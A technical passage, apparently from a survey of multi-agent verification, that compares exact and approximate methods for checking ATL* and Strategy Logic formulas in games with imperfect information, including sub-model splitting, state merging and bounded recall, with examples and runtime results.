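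The tool's designers assumed perfect information, but it also gives correct answers for games with public actions if the formula contains no knowledge operators and the semantics is objective. Running it once for each initial state is enough.

Keeping formulas short helps less when they contain knowledge operators, because the known algorithm for public actions then takes exponential time in the size of the game, even for a short formula. Under hierarchical information, short formulas mostly don't help, because each different view in a ranked team adds an exponential to the complexity in the size of the game, even when the goal is only to reach a target. Keeping the number of views small does help.

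These bounds are stated in terms of a game's number of states, which can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the game. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) corrects earlier results by Huang, Chen and Su on compactly described games with memoryless strategies. Tools like MCMAS-SLK, which checks Strategy Logic with knowledge, also use memoryless strategies and so avoid the added complexity of perfect recall.

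### Upper and lower bounds for excluded formulas

If a formula is not hierarchical, changing the observations can still give a partial answer. Take two teammates with incomparable views and the formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o₁ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^o₂ φ, where φ contains no further strategy quantifiers. There are two hierarchical formulas close to it:

- ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^nothing ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^o₂ φ gives the first teammate less information. If this is true, so is the original.
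- ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o₁ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^full φ gives the second teammate more information. If this is false, so is the original.

In the game with private bits, the replies must be equal unless both bits are 1. The team loses if teammate 1 sees nothing and wins if teammate 2 sees both bits, so the two bounds do not determine whether the team can win the original game. If the replies had to be equal in every case, the first formula would be true, because both teammates could always reply 0.

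Kurpiewski's thesis develops bounds of this kind for ATL with memoryless strategies. In an earlier paper, Kurpiewski and others tested such bounds on increasingly large versions of Bridge. The bounds take less computation to check than the original formulas.

### Splitting a game into sub-models

Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, take a different approach for ATL* with perfect recall. They look for parts of the game in which the relevant players never confuse two states, and solve these parts as games with perfect information. After replacing each negated atom in the formula with a new atom, their method works as follows:

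1. If two states look the same to a player who belongs to one of the formula's coalitions, make two copies of the game and delete one of the states from each. Repeat this until no such pairs remain.
2. Turn each resulting part into two sub-models. In both, any move to a deleted state leads to an extra state that the play never leaves. All atoms are false there in the negative sub-model and true in the positive one.
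3. Check the strategic parts of the formula in both sub-models. If a coalition succeeds in the negative sub-model, it also succeeds in the original game, because it gained nothing by leaving the sub-model. If it fails in the positive one, where leaving is as good as possible, it also fails in the original game.
4. Mark the states of the original game with these results, and replace any remaining strategic operators with "on all plays" for a lower bound and "on some play" for an upper bound. The formula is true if the lower bound is true and false if the upper bound is false. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

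Their main example is a Mars rover with eleven states. Before the mission, a mechanic checks the rover's arm, mast or wheels, and the rover cannot tell which. This gives three states that look the same to the rover, and so three sub-models that each keep one of them. One formula means that the rover and the mechanic can start the mission, after which the rover alone can photograph a rock and return. The formula is true in a negative sub-model because the mechanic can choose the check that this sub-model keeps. The program confirmed this formula and refuted two others in 0.2 seconds. On a version with 300 states, it took about ten minutes.

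Ferrando and Malvone also generated 10,000 random games for each level of hidden information, from none to complete. The program gave a definite answer for almost 80% of them, and this share hardly changed with the amount of hidden information.

The carriage game shows that the method can fail to confirm a true formula. Suppose the carriage starts at position 0. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X ¬pos1 is true, because robot 1 can wait. Since robot 1 cannot distinguish positions 0 and 2, the method produces the parts {0, 1} and {1, 2}. In the first part, waiting may take the carriage to the deleted position 2, so the method returns "unknown".

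The second part does not contain the starting position. The published pseudocode marks only the positions that a part keeps, so position 0 stays unmarked and the algorithm wrongly returns "false". Marking all deleted positions as possible successes when computing the upper bound corrects this. The random experiments counted definite answers but did not compare them with the correct answers, so if the program follows the pseudocode, some of the 80% may be wrong.

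The number of parts can also grow quickly. A game with 20 separate pairs of states that look the same has 2²⁰ parts, or about a million.

### Merging states that look the same

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems*, merge states instead of deleting them. They put two states in the same group if a chain of states connects them in which each state looks the same as the next to at least one member of the coalition. The same chains define common knowledge within the coalition. The groups become the positions of a new game with perfect information. If an atom is true in some states of a group and false in others, it is undefined for that group.

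The new game has two kinds of transition. For a given joint action, there is a may-transition from group G to group H if at least one state in G leads to H, and a must-transition if every state in G does. A formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if A can guarantee ψ using only actions that have must-transitions, even when the play can follow any may-transition. It is false if every strategy of A fails on some play that follows must-transitions, even when A can also use actions that have only may-transitions. Otherwise it is undefined. True and false answers carry over to the original game. Jamroga and colleagues show that the complexity of verification grows only linearly with the number of truth values, so the third value adds little to it.

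If the answer is undefined, the method tries to split a group. In an example from the journal version by Belardinelli and colleagues, two trains and a controller each choose left or right at a junction. The first train does not see what the second chose, and the controller cannot tell which train agreed with it. The abstraction for the first train and the controller merges all four outcomes of their choices into one group, so it is undefined whether the two agreed on "left". But the two choose different actions in the outcomes on the left than in those on the right, so any fixed pair of strategies leads to only one side and the method can safely split the group. It then finds that the two can agree on "left" and complete the crossing. In the 2019 paper, the user had to choose which group to split, but the journal version automates this choice.

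Splitting does not always help. For ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X ¬pos1 in the carriage game, the method merges positions 0 and 2. Waiting at position 2 may lead to position 1, so the formula is undefined. The carriage can stay at 0 or at 2 after the same action by robot 1, so the method cannot separate the two positions. The single-player construction, which tracks the set of possible positions, gives the correct answer immediately.

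The journal version includes experiments on 7,000 random extensions of the train game, 1,000 of each size. It used extensions of this game because most completely random games needed no splitting. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. Belardinelli and colleagues do not report how many answers remained undefined.

They also compared the method with bounded recall, which limits how many past rounds a strategy may use. The test was a voting game in which a coercer may punish voters after waiting for some number of rounds. The formula is false in all cases. Running times are in seconds, and the range for bounded recall covers limits from 7 to 13 rounds:

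| Voters | Waiting rounds | Merging states | Bounded recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 135.3 | 2.8 to 18.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 139.1 | 3.2 to 18.5, undefined for limit 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 143.6 | no answer within two hours |
| 3 | 6 | 3,508.4 | 7.7 to 1,503.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3,762.5 | 7.7 to 1,042.6, undefined for limit 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,915.1 | no answer within two hours |

Merging states is slower on the smaller cases, but longer waiting times hardly affect it. Adding a third voter makes it about 26 times slower, mainly because the program lists every state and transition explicitly. None of these runs required splitting. On the train game, merging and splitting gave a definite answer, but bounded recall did not. However, merging works only for formulas whose strategic operators all name the same coalition, a limit that bounded recall does not have.

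The main examples do not need an approximate method. In the rover game, the mechanic sees everything the rover sees, so the two are ranked and the exact algorithm for ATL* with hierarchical information applies. In the train game, the controller confuses two states only if it forgets whether it chose left or right. If it remembers, it knows the full state and ranks above the train. The approximate methods do have working software, though, and can also be tried on games without a ranking.

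*VITAMIN* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) presents a framework that makes such methods easier to combine because it keeps the format of the game separate from the logic of the formula. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* extends the use of a third truth value from ATL* to Strategy Logic.
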